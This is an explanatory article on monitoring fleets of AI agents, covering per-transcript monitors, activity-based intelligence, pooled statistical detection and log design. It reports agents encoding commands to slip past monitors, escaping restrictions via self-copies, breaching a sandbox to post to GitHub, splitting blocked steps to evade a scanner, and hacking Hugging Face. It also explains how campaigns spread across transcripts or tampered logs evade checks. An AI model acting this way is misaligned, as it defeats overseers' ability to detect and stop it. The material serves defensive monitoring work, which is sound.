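# Monitoring fleets of AI agents through patterns of activity

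## Two ways to watch AI agents

Monitoring AI agents means checking what they do while they work, so that people can notice and stop harmful or unauthorised actions. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write text. A user gives it a task, such as fixing a piece of software, and the agent runs commands, edits files, searches the web or calls other programs. Each of these actions is known as a tool call. The agent reads the result of each call before choosing the next, and it may continue for hours or days with no person involved.

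Companies usually run more than one AI agent. An agent fleet is all the agents that one developer, company or service runs, often as copies of the same model. Every agent run leaves a transcript, a record of the agent's instructions, its tool calls and their results, and its written reasoning if the developer has access to it. OpenAI calls this a trajectory.

Most monitoring systems compare these transcripts one at a time with a description of bad conduct. Activity-based monitoring compares records with one another and looks for misbehaviour in patterns across many agents, accounts or days. It borrows from activity-based intelligence, a method that American analysts developed during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

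### Scoring one transcript at a time

A per-transcript monitor is a classifier or a language model that scores one transcript, or one step of it, without any other transcript as input. It receives the transcript and a description of the conduct the operator wants to catch, and returns a number or a severity grade. A score above a threshold sends an alert to a person, or first to a stronger model, to read the transcript and decide whether anything was wrong. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless work, so the operator has to consider how many alerts the reviewers can read when setting it.

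OpenAI described a system of this kind in March 2026. Its staff use agents to write code, and a language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) reviewed 99.9% of that traffic. The rest came mostly from bespoke or local set-ups. The monitor received everything the agent had received and done, including its tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI also ran several different monitors, including older models, over each trajectory, which offers some protection if one monitor shares the agent's faults or hides its misbehavior.

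Over tens of millions of trajectories, the system produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity outside tests. Some agents had encoded their commands to get past monitors, called copies of themselves to escape a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no sabotage, scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

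These figures count alerts, so a low count could mean either that there was little misbehaviour or that the monitor missed it. OpenAI had one check on this, which was that the monitor had flagged every incident employees reported on their own, plus others they had not reported. That is reassuring about clumsy misbehaviour, but it is little evidence about careful misbehaviour, because employees report only what they notice, and they and the monitor could both miss an agent that hid its conduct well.

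The monitor in March already covered whole conversations, but many other safety controls work on single actions, such as blocking a forbidden command or asking the user to approve a sensitive one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why such controls fail with long-running agents. The company had given some staff access to an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, then found one and published its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems'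 private solutions, and the model got around the scanner by taking steps that could each look acceptable alone.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it grows and can halt the session. Engineers then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The test is weak because it drew on failures the company already knew about and OpenAI gives no catch rate.

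The 99.9% figure applied to internal coding traffic, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring had not covered every training and inference run that used tools. The company published this in August, a month after an incident in which, by its own account, agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation communicated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

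In the August system, activation classifiers, which are detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, run on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. When they flag something, automated investigators with more computing power examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though the share varies considerably between workloads. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers ahead of the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent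 and an automated investigation.

In the escalation that OpenAI described in August, the first signal still has to come from a single run, and some misbehaviour may not provide one. Suppose forty agents each copy a different fortieth of a customer list to a shared folder, and each has an ordinary reason to read its part. Or suppose one agent loosens a single security test in a new session every morning. Either would be a campaign, meaning a set of actions spread over many transcripts that serves one harmful aim. Each transcript could look unremarkable, and a more capable reader of single transcripts would help only a little, because the evidence lies in how the transcripts fit together.

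### Activity-based intelligence

Military analysts had faced a similar difficulty. During the Cold War, American intelligence mostly watched for tanks, ships and aircraft. Analysts knew what these looked like and roughly where to find them. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan lived among civilians, and an insurgent driving across a city looked like any other driver. Analysts often had no known target to point a camera at, so they had to work out who was worth attention from what people did and whom they dealt with.

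In an interview for *A Better Toolbox*, a 2012 article in Trajectory Magazine, Robert Zitz, a former senior executive at three American intelligence agencies, traced the method to special operations forces deployed after the September 2001 attacks. These units combined intercepted communications and imagery with informants' reports and public sources. According to David Gauthier of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, analysts deployed to the two countries began putting all their data into one large database between about 2004 and 2006. They had noticed that location was the only field common to every kind of data. When a new report came in, an analyst could look up what else the database held for that location, follow the people or vehicles seen there to other places, and repeat the search at each one. Practitioners called this geo-chaining and used it to uncover insurgent networks.

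Parts of the idea were older. Scott White, a former associate deputy director of the CIA, pointed in Trajectory Magazine to the US Navy's network of underwater microphones, which tracked submarines continuously in the 1970s and 1980s. For years practitioners could not agree on a definition of the method. American defence officials eventually defined it as an approach that draws on several kinds of intelligence and analyses data about activities and transactions to identify unknowns, build up knowledge of objects and networks, and decide what to collect next. An activity is something a person or vehicle does, and a transaction is an exchange, such as a phone call or a payment. Patrick Biltgen and Stephen Ryan later wrote what Trajectory Magazine's *Demystifying ABI* calls the first public textbook on the subject.

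Four working principles set the method apart from the older practice. Analysts index all data by place and time, ideally at the moment of collection, even if no one has a use for it yet. Gauthier's example in Trajectory Magazine was a record of the licence plate of every vehicle in Baghdad. Most of the plates might never matter, but after an attack a few would. He compared this kind of record to a police fingerprint database, which is useful because it exists before the crime.

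Analysts also combine sources before they analyse them. In the traditional process, specialists in imagery or intercepted communications each finish their own work, and another analyst then merges their reports. A detail that means nothing to the imagery specialist never reaches the person who could have matched it with an intercept. Advocates of the method have illustrated this loss with the chemical attack in Syria on 21 August 2013. The White House said nine days later that American agencies had collected signs of the preparations from informants, intercepts and imagery in the three days before the attack. The advocates suggest that the pieces may have made sense only when someone put them together afterwards, though they concede that this is conjecture.

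Under data neutrality, analysts treat all sources as equal at the outset, so a social media post gets the same initial consideration as a secret report. They still have to allow for each source's errors. Biltgen called data neutrality one of the hardest ideas for intelligence agencies to accept. Sequence neutrality means that old data may explain new data as readily as the reverse. Analysts tag and keep records they cannot interpret because, as Biltgen told Trajectory Magazine, the answers sometimes come in before the questions.

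The list was not quite settled in 2012. The magazine's version has no separate principle about combining sources early. Its fourth principle is knowledge management, which means that analysts who discover a network should store it in a form that software can search, because a written report helps only the people who read it.

The people who explained the method in public were mostly officials who used it and contractors with an interest in selling it. They gave examples but no detection rates. Mark Lowenthal, who ran a training company for analysts, warned in the same article that users needed to learn the method's limits so they would not expect too much of it. The intelligence literature is therefore useful for ideas about how to organise records, but it provides little evidence that those ideas catch more offenders.

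### From places to accounts and files

Time carries over to software easily, since computer logs record the date and hour of each action. Physical place doesn't, because an agent may run on any of a thousand machines and its location is usually of no use to an investigator. Investigators can instead use identifiers for the things agents work with: accounts, credentials (the passwords and keys that open a system), machines, files, code repositories and network addresses. When two agents write to the same obscure file, it counts as a meeting, much like two drivers parking at the same house.

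The basic unit is the event record, a log of one action with its time, actor, tool and target, such as "14:02, agent 17, file upload, shared folder B". With enough of these records, an investigator can do the equivalent of geo-chaining. The investigator starts at folder B, lists every agent that wrote to it, then lists what else those agents touched. In the case of the divided customer list, the investigator would find that forty harmless-looking reads led to one folder.

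Analysts have to define the actor more carefully for AI agents than for a car in Baghdad, which stays the same car all day. An agent may exist for ten minutes, a hundred agents may share one credential, and a single agent may use three accounts. Analysts therefore assign events to an entity, which can be an agent, an account, a credential or an operator, depending on what they want to find out. Deciding which records belong to the same entity is called entity resolution. Analysts can then build a baseline, a statistical description of the entity's normal activity, such as how many files it opens in an hour and which systems it contacts. Intelligence analysts call this a pattern of life.

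The other principles apply to agents more directly. Combining sources early means joining transcripts with network and access logs before anyone has judged the transcripts harmless. Data neutrality is especially useful here because an agent's written reasoning is its own account of what it did, and a network log can contradict it. Sequence neutrality means keeping old records, so that investigators responding to an alarm in June can go back and check what happened in March. They may then use cross-transcript review, in which a model or a person judges several related transcripts together.

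Unlike a military analyst, the operator of a fleet owns the machines, so it can log nearly everything, and it knows what instructions the agents received. But copies of one model with similar instructions will often do the same thing at the same moment for innocent reasons, so coordination is harder to recognise among them than among strangers in a city. Logging what agents do also records what their users do, which reduces those users' privacy.

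### Measuring a monitor

The two approaches can be compared on three measures. The examples in the table use a hypothetical fleet that produces 100,000 transcripts in a week, 20 of which are harmful.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The share of real cases that a monitor catches | It catches 15 of the 20 harmful transcripts: 75% |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless cases that a monitor flags | It flags 200 of the 99,980 harmless transcripts: 0.2% |
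| Time to detection | The steps or days between the first harmful act and the first alarm | The act takes place on Monday and the alarm comes on Thursday: 3 days |

A false positive rate of 0.2% sounds small, yet reviewers in this example would open 215 alerts to find 15 real cases.

Recall also depends on whether transcripts or campaigns are counted. If the 20 harmful transcripts all belong to one campaign, a monitor that catches one of them has a recall of 5% by transcript and 100% by campaign. That single alert may be enough to expose the campaign, provided the reviewer then looks for the other 19. A per-transcript monitor can therefore stop a campaign without recognising the whole of it, as long as one agent does something detectably harmful. Activity-based monitoring is worth adding only where no agent does so, or where the first detectable act comes too late. A fair test should therefore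 measure how much detection it adds to a good per-transcript monitor, for both coordinated and slow misbehaviour, and how many false alarms and how much loss of privacy it causes.

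## When weak signals add up and when they do not

In the customer-list example, each of the forty agents would leave a transcript that looks ordinary. A monitor that pools the transcripts can do much better than one that reads them one at a time, but only under certain conditions, and a small change in those conditions can remove nearly all the benefit.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a per-transcript monitor gives every transcript a suspicion score $x$. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly that score points to harm:

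$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

Here $f_1(x)$ is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the score if the transcript is harmful, and $f_0(x)$ is the same if it is harmless. A positive log-likelihood ratio is evidence of harm, and a negative one is evidence against it. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add, and the evidence from a group of independent transcripts is the sum of their log-likelihood ratios.

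The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 guarantees that flagging a group when this sum passes a threshold catches at least as much as any other rule that uses the same scores and has the same false positive rate. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, compare simpler tests against this one. But the operator has to know both distributions to use it, and nobody knows in advance how a campaign will score. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, warn that the test may fail if the operator misjudges the strength or rarity of the signal.

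If harmless transcripts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful transcripts have the same distribution shifted up by $\delta$, the log-likelihood ratio for a score $x$ is $\delta x - \delta^2/2$. With $\delta = 0.3$, this is $0.3x - 0.045$, so a score of 1 is only about 1.3 times as likely for a harmful transcript as for a harmless one. A monitor that flags single transcripts scoring above 2.33 would have a false positive rate of 1% and catch 2% of the harmful ones.

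Since 0.045 is a constant, adding the log-likelihood ratios ranks groups in the same order as adding the scores. Over $n$ harmful transcripts, the sum of the scores has a mean of $0.3n$. The noise grows more slowly because independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{0.3\,n}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.3\sqrt{n}$$

which is 0.3 for one transcript and 3 for a hundred. Doubling the shift does as much as quadrupling the number of transcripts, so a better per-transcript monitor also makes a better pooled one.

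Now suppose an operator has linked 100 transcripts that all belong to one campaign, and accepts a 1% chance of flagging a group of 100 harmless ones. The sum of 100 harmless scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and it exceeds 23.3 in 1% of cases. The campaign's sum has a mean of 30. Writing $Z$ for a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance of catching the campaign is

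$$P\left(Z > \frac{23.3 - 30}{10}\right) = P(Z > -0.67) = 75\%$$

A monitor that flags the group on its highest single score needs a strict threshold, because 100 harmless transcripts give it 100 chances of a false alarm. For independent scores, each transcript may raise a false alarm with probability $1-(1-0.01)^{1/100}$, or about 0.0001, which puts the threshold at 3.72. A harmful score passes it with probability $P(Z > 3.42) = 0.000315$. The chance that at least one of the hundred does so is

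$$1-(1-0.000315)^{100} = 3\%$$

Having more transcripts greatly improves detection when the scores are summed, but hardly improves it when only the highest score is used. Summing the scores catches 20% of campaigns with 25 transcripts and more than 99.9% with 400, while using the highest score catches about 3% in both cases.

These figures hold only if the operator has linked the right transcripts. If the group contains only 50 of the campaign's 100 transcripts, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 3 to 2.1 and the sum catches 42%. Including the whole campaign but adding 100 harmless transcripts has the same effect.

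### Where the sum fails

The table gives the results for the original example and for three variations, all with a 1% false positive rate for the group.

| The 100 linked transcripts | Highest score catches | Sum catches |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful, shift of 0.3 | 3% | 75% |
| Only 10 harmful, shift of 0.3 | 1% | 2% |
| Only 1 harmful, shift of 5 | 90% | 3% |
| All harmful, shift of 0.3, scores correlated at 0.05 | 3% | 14% |

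In the diluted campaign, 90 of the linked agents are doing ordinary work in the same folder. The mean of the sum falls to 3 while its standard deviation stays at 10, so the chance of detection is $P(Z > 2.33 - 0.3) = 2\%$, close to the 1% rate at which harmless groups set off the alarm. Even an operator who knew which ten transcripts to add up would catch only 8% of such campaigns, because the combined signal of 3 is smaller than the noise of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

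When all the evidence lies in one transcript, with a shift of 5, a test on the highest score detects it with probability $P(Z > 3.72 - 5) = 90\%$. A test on the sum detects it with probability of only $P(Z > 2.33 - 0.5) = 3\%$, because the other 99 transcripts add only noise, leaving the sum with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10.

This problem also occurs within single inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied activation probes, which combine readings from every token into one decision. The team hid requests for cyberattacks in very long inputs, many close to a million tokens. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.13% of them. One that relied on maxima missed none but flagged 82.14% of long harmless inputs. Many of those false alarms probably occurred because the team had chosen its thresholds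 on short inputs, and the maximum of a million noisy values tends to be much higher than the maximum of a few thousand. The probe the team selected averages readings over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless inputs.

Correlation does its damage in a different way. Suppose a fleet starts using a new software library that makes harmless file operations look odd to the monitor. Every agent that uses it will score a little higher on the same day. If each pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the sum is

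$$n\,[1 + (n-1)\rho] = 100 \times (1 + 99 \times 0.05) = 595$$

instead of 100, and the standard deviation rises from 10 to 24.4. To keep false positives at 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold from 23.3 to 56.7. The campaign's sum still has a mean of 30, so the chance of detection is $P(Z > (56.7-30)/24.4) = P(Z > 1.10) = 14\%$. An operator who overlooked the correlation and left the threshold at 23.3 would flag 17% of harmless groups.

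Collecting more transcripts does not solve this, because the shared part of the error never averages out. The signal-to-noise ratio cannot exceed $0.3/\sqrt{0.05} = 1.34$ however large the campaign is, so the sum cannot catch more than 16%. The highest score is much less sensitive to correlation and still catches about 3%.

### How much error do agents share?

The value of 0.05 is an assumption. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found far stronger dependence in a different setting. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that require rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers by the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906, and averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. But nearly all of the correlation came from the question. After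 they subtracted the model's average error on that question in that run, the errors of different copies were almost uncorrelated.

That suggests monitors could correct for shared error by comparing a group with other agents doing the same task. Suppose the operator has 100 harmless transcripts with the same shared error as the campaign, and tests the difference between the two averages. The shared error cancels, leaving a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.95/100} = 0.138$, so a shift of 0.3 is 2.2 standard deviations and the chance of detection rises from 14% to 44%. This works only if the comparison agents are not part of the campaign.

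Evidence from real agent sessions suggests that the correlation could be higher than 0.05. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions and measured, among other things, how far each agent departed from its plan and how many of its actions its final report left out. On three such measures, sessions in the same code repository had correlations between 0.082 and 0.155. If suspicion scores were similarly correlated, the sum in the worked example would catch between 6% and 9% of campaigns. These measures are not suspicion scores, though, so they give only a rough idea of the scale.

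Using more monitors on the same transcript runs into the same limit. A common summary is the effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten language-model judges which of two responses was better. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Even three frontier models from different companies, which were right 91–93% of the time, had errors that correlated at 0.56, so they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

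Researchers disagree about how much it helps to choose models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from one. Mixing strong and weak models did add independent information. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. This somewhat supports OpenAI's practice of running older models alongside newer ones, although the mixed panel was slightly less accurate by majority vote than the best three-model panel (91.5% against 93.3%).

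Operators can correct for correlation if they measure it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the observed dependence within each group to the usual estimate of uncertainty. For a fleet, operators can do the equivalent by summing the signals for many harmless groups of the kind the monitor will judge, then setting the threshold from how much those sums vary. Ignoring correlation can overstate the evidence. In one set of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant result in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each question as one observation.

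### A few signals among many transcripts

Summing the scores of all transcripts works when most of them carry some signal, and using the highest score works when one carries a strong signal. Neither is reliable in intermediate cases. For example, if a campaign shifted the scores of 1,000 out of a million transcripts by 2 standard deviations, the sum would detect it 37% of the time and the highest score 15%, at a 1% false positive rate.

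The statistician John Tukey proposed testing in such cases whether the number of significant results is itself surprisingly high, and called this higher criticism. He illustrated it with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

Donoho and Jin extended the idea in 2004 by checking every significance level instead of only 5%. Applied to a fleet, the procedure has three steps:

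1. Convert each score into a p-value, the probability that a harmless transcript would score at least as high.
2. Sort the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest.
3. For each $i$ up to $n/2$, compare the observed fraction $i/n$ with the expected fraction $p_{(i)}$, and keep the largest standardised excess:

$$HC = \max_{1 \le i \le n/2} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1-p_{(i)}\right)}}$$

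In the fleet of a million, about 500,000 harmless scores would lie above 0, and the campaign adds 477. The harmless count has a standard deviation of 500, so the excess is too small to distinguish from chance. Above 3.5, the operator would expect 233 harmless scores with a standard deviation of 15, and the campaign adds 67. That excess is more than four standard deviations, although no single score stands out. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated this case 100 times with and without the signal, and the two sets of higher-criticism values were well separated.

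Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism*, calculated how well the method works on smaller samples. They also tested a modified Berk–Jones statistic, which uses a likelihood ratio to measure the same excess of small p-values. The table adds the corresponding figures for the sum and the highest score. All four tests use 1,000 independent scores and a 1% false positive rate.

| Chance that each score carries a signal | Shift | Sum | Highest score | Higher criticism | Modified Berk–Jones |
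|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 | 24% | 55% | 68% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 5% | 86% | 89% | 87% |

The specialised tests help most when there are several moderate signals. With about five strong ones, the highest score does nearly as well.

Some campaigns are too faint for any test. Donoho and Jin write the number of shifted scores as $n^{1-\beta}$ and the size of the shift as $\sqrt{2r \log n}$. As $n$ grows, detection becomes reliable if $r$ exceeds a boundary and impossible if it falls below:

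$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2} & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

For a million transcripts, the formula implies that 32 harmful ones need a shift of about 2.6 to be detectable, and a single one needs about 5.3. These figures are approximate because the theory describes very large samples.

Higher criticism also has practical weaknesses. It needs accurate p-values far out in the tail. In disease surveillance, researchers get them by ranking each new count against past counts, but an operator who used this method with 999 past harmless transcripts could never get a p-value below 0.001. Li and Fithian point out that very slight correlations can make the test raise far too many false alarms, which is a serious objection to using it on fleets of copies.

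They also question its theoretical advantage. Donoho and Jin assumed in 2004 that all the signals were equally strong. If strengths vary enough, with a distribution whose tail is at least as heavy as a normal one, the highest score performs as well in large samples as any other test for rare signals. Strengths would probably vary this way in a careless campaign, since some subtasks look worse than others. But a careful planner would divide the work so that every transcript looked equally mild, and the highest score would then perform poorly.

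Even when higher criticism correctly raises an alarm, it may not show which transcripts are responsible. Scan statistics help locate them by using the connections between transcripts. The monitor computes a score for each neighbourhood, such as all agents that wrote to one folder, and flags the neighbourhood with the highest score. *Locality statistics for anomaly detection in time series of graphs* (2013) applies this approach to changing communication networks. *Detecting Anomalous Activity on Networks with the Graph Fourier Scan Statistic* (2013) shows that when the signal is in a cluster, a related method can outperform both averaging over the whole network and checking each node alone.

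Suppose 100 agents work in ten folders, ten agents to each, and all the agents in one folder belong to a campaign with a shift of 1. At a 1% false positive rate, testing the sum of all 100 scores detects this campaign 9% of the time, and testing the highest single score detects it 4% of the time. Adding up the scores in each folder and testing the highest total detects it 53% of the time, after allowing for ten chances of a false alarm.

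The advantage depends on having few groups to search. If the operator did not know about the folders and looked for the ten most suspicious agents overall, the search would cover about 17 trillion possible groups. The ten highest scores among 100 harmless agents average about 1.7, well above the campaign's average of 1, so the search would usually select harmless agents. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) found that some established scan methods do not account for the size of their search, which reduces their power to detect subtle signals.

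### Choosing a monitor for each kind of misbehaviour

A monitor that scores each transcript and flags on the highest score is suited to catching a single flagrant act, such as one agent uploading a file of passwords. Summing the scores is better suited to a task divided evenly among many agents, provided that something links the agents, such as a shared folder, and the operator can compare them with others doing similar work. Summing also suits a single agent that loosens a security test every morning, but finding the day the behaviour began requires methods for detecting change over time.

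If only some agents in a busy fleet are involved, a scan over folders, accounts or credentials is usually the better choice. Higher criticism is a fallback for when nothing links the agents, and is mainly useful for showing the operator that a wider investigation is worthwhile. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise between the highest score and the full sum. Its monitor groups similar transcripts and adds up only the $k$ highest scores in each group. This limits the noise from harmless members, though the monitor's advantage still narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

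Operators who do not know which pattern a campaign will follow can run both the highest-score test and the sum, giving each a false positive rate of 0.5% to keep the total at or below 1%. In the worked example, the sum then catches 66% of evenly spread campaigns instead of 75%, and the highest score catches 87% of concentrated ones instead of 90%. In simulations by Li and Fithian, a combination of the highest-score test and a test that adds squared scores similarly had high power whether signals were rare or common.

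## Recording activity and linking it to the right actor

The pooled tests in the previous section start from a group of linked transcripts. To form such a group, an operator has to record what the agents do and then decide which records belong to the same actor.

### What to record, and where

An event record needs to include the time, actor, tool and target of an action. It also needs to show which run of the agent took the action, which credential it used, who or what started the run, and whether the action succeeded. If the agent uploaded a file, a fingerprint of the file's contents helps investigators recognize it elsewhere, where it may have another name.

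Many systems do not keep this context. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, criticises the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Under MCP, a tool call carries no reference to the user's consent or the policy that justified it, and each tool's records end up in a separate log. An operator can fix much of this by giving every user request an identifier and copying it into each resulting call.

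Operators can take event records at several points, and an agent has a different chance of tampering at each.

| Where | What it shows | What it leaves out | Could an agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and responses, with account and time | What happened on the agent's machine, unless the agent's software reports it | Not without breaking in, though the agent chooses what it writes |
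| Agent software | Tool calls, results, subagents | Scripts that keep running after the agent stops | Yes, if it can write to the log's location |
| The agent's machine | Programs started, connections opened | Often, activity inside containers and virtual machines | Yes, with administrator rights |
| Tool server | Requests to that tool and their effects | Everything done with other tools | Not without breaking in, though it can send false details |
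| Network | Destinations, times, data volumes | Encrypted content | Not directly, though it may find another route |
| Identity system | Which credentials exist and who received them | What the holder did afterwards | Not without breaking in, though it can use another agent's credential |

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, gives an example from the third row. Sysmon, a logging tool for Windows, can record that a program looked up the address of a language-model service and then started a command shell. A rule matching this sequence would catch short-lived agents that a periodic scan misses, but not agents running inside virtual machines or entirely in the cloud.

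The agent software usually keeps the most detailed log, often on the machine where the agent runs commands, so the agent may be able to alter it. Operators can reduce this risk by sending each record immediately to a server that the agent cannot reach. They can also include in each record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Chaining does not reveal actions that the software never logged. To find those, the operator needs a second log for comparison. For example, if the tool server recorded fifty uploads and the agent software recorded forty-nine, someone should look for the missing one.

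### What counts as the same agent

Whether two runs belong to the same agent depends on what the analyst means by "same". Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent (a model with particular instructions and tools), the workload (one running process) and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. Thousands of workloads may run the same agent configuration at once, with identical weights and prompts.

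For monitoring, the useful entities range from a single run to the organisation behind it.

| Entity | What it groups | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The events in one transcript | It may end before anyone can learn what is normal for it |
| Run family | A run and the subagents it started | The link to the parent is easily lost |
| Configuration | Runs with the same model, instructions and tools | A small change of instructions creates a new one |
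| Credential | Events that used one key or password | Many agents may share it |
| Account | Activity under one customer's name | One operator may hold thousands |
| Operator | Everything one person or organisation runs | Analysts often have to infer it |

The credential is the easiest of these to log but often the least informative. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. If forty agents share a key, a tool server that logs only the key will attribute all their work to one actor.

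Subagents create the opposite problem, because one actor's work appears under many names. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) noted that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a subagent. An operator who controls the software can record the parent of every run the software launches, but an agent that calls a model directly through another service leaves no such record. Chan and colleagues also suggested combining the logs of successive agents when one in effect continues another's work, for instance by taking over its memory.

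No single level of grouping events suits every investigation. If an agent loosens one security test each morning for a month, its thirty runs look unrelated until the analyst groups events by configuration or code repository. The safest course is to keep every identifier on every event record so that analysts can choose the grouping later.

### The Fellegi–Sunter method

When two records have no reliable identifier in common, analysts have to infer a link from details that are each unreliable. Statisticians have long faced this problem with records of people. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes a 1959 computer program that matched 34,138 birth records in British Columbia with 114,471 marriage records. The names contained spelling variations and the records shared no identifying number, but the program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7%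 of its links were wrong.

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave the approach a formal theory in 1969. For each field $i$, such as a surname or a payment card, the analyst estimates two probabilities:

- $m_i$, the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same entity
- $u_i$, the probability that it agrees when they belong to different entities

Each field then contributes a weight:

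$$w_i = \begin{cases} \log_2 \dfrac{m_i}{u_i} & \text{if the field agrees} \\[2ex] \log_2 \dfrac{1-m_i}{1-u_i} & \text{if it differs} \end{cases}$$

The total weight $W$, summed over all fields, is the log-likelihood ratio of the previous section applied to a pair of records. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds of a match. The analyst sets two thresholds, links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person for review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given rates of wrong links and wrong rejections, no other rule sends fewer pairs to review.

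Suppose an AI provider wants to know whether accounts A and B have the same operator. The accounts use different payment cards, but they share a range of network addresses and a prompt template, and one tends to start work just as the other stops.

| Field | $m$ | $u$ | If it agrees | If it differs | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 0.4 | 0.0001 | +12.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Network address range | 0.5 | 0.01 | +5.6 | −1.0 | +5.6 |
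| Timing | 0.7 | 0.05 | +3.8 | −1.7 | +3.8 |
| Prompt template | 0.8 | 0.02 | +5.3 | −2.3 | +5.3 |
| Total | | | | | +14.0 |

The different cards are only weak evidence against a link, because a large operator would often use several. A total of 14.0 means this pattern is about 17,000 times as likely for accounts that share an operator as for unrelated accounts.

That sounds conclusive, but there are far more unrelated pairs. A provider with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs to consider. If one campaign runs 40 of the accounts, and no other operator has more than one, only 780 pairs belong together, or about one in 64,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A and B match is

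$$\frac{1}{1 + 64{,}000/17{,}000} \approx 21\%$$

If the two accounts also shared a card, the total would be 26.7 and the probability above 99.9%.

With thresholds of 10 and 20, the provider could expect to link 218 pairs automatically, 212 of them correctly. About 1,100 pairs would go to reviewers, and 222 of those would be real matches. The other 346 real matches would fall below the lower threshold. The provider could recover some of these indirectly, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A and C must also match.

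The sum is valid only if the fields are independent once the true status of the pair is known, and Binette and Steorts warn that this often fails. Suppose the 10,000 accounts include 100 companies with ten accounts each. Colleagues share an office network, working hours and perhaps a company template, so these fields can all agree innocently. If all three agree for half of the 4,500 pairs of colleagues, the probability that A and B belong to the campaign falls from 21% to under 5%.

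Analysts can estimate $m$ from pairs they have already confirmed and $u$ from random pairs, nearly all of which are unrelated. They can also make the fields more specific. A template is strong evidence if it occurs in only two accounts, but weak if thousands of customers copied it from a public tutorial. Comparing every pair takes too long for large services, so analysts first sort records into blocks, for example by address range, and compare only within each block. This misses links between accounts that fall into different blocks.

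### The distillation campaigns of 2026

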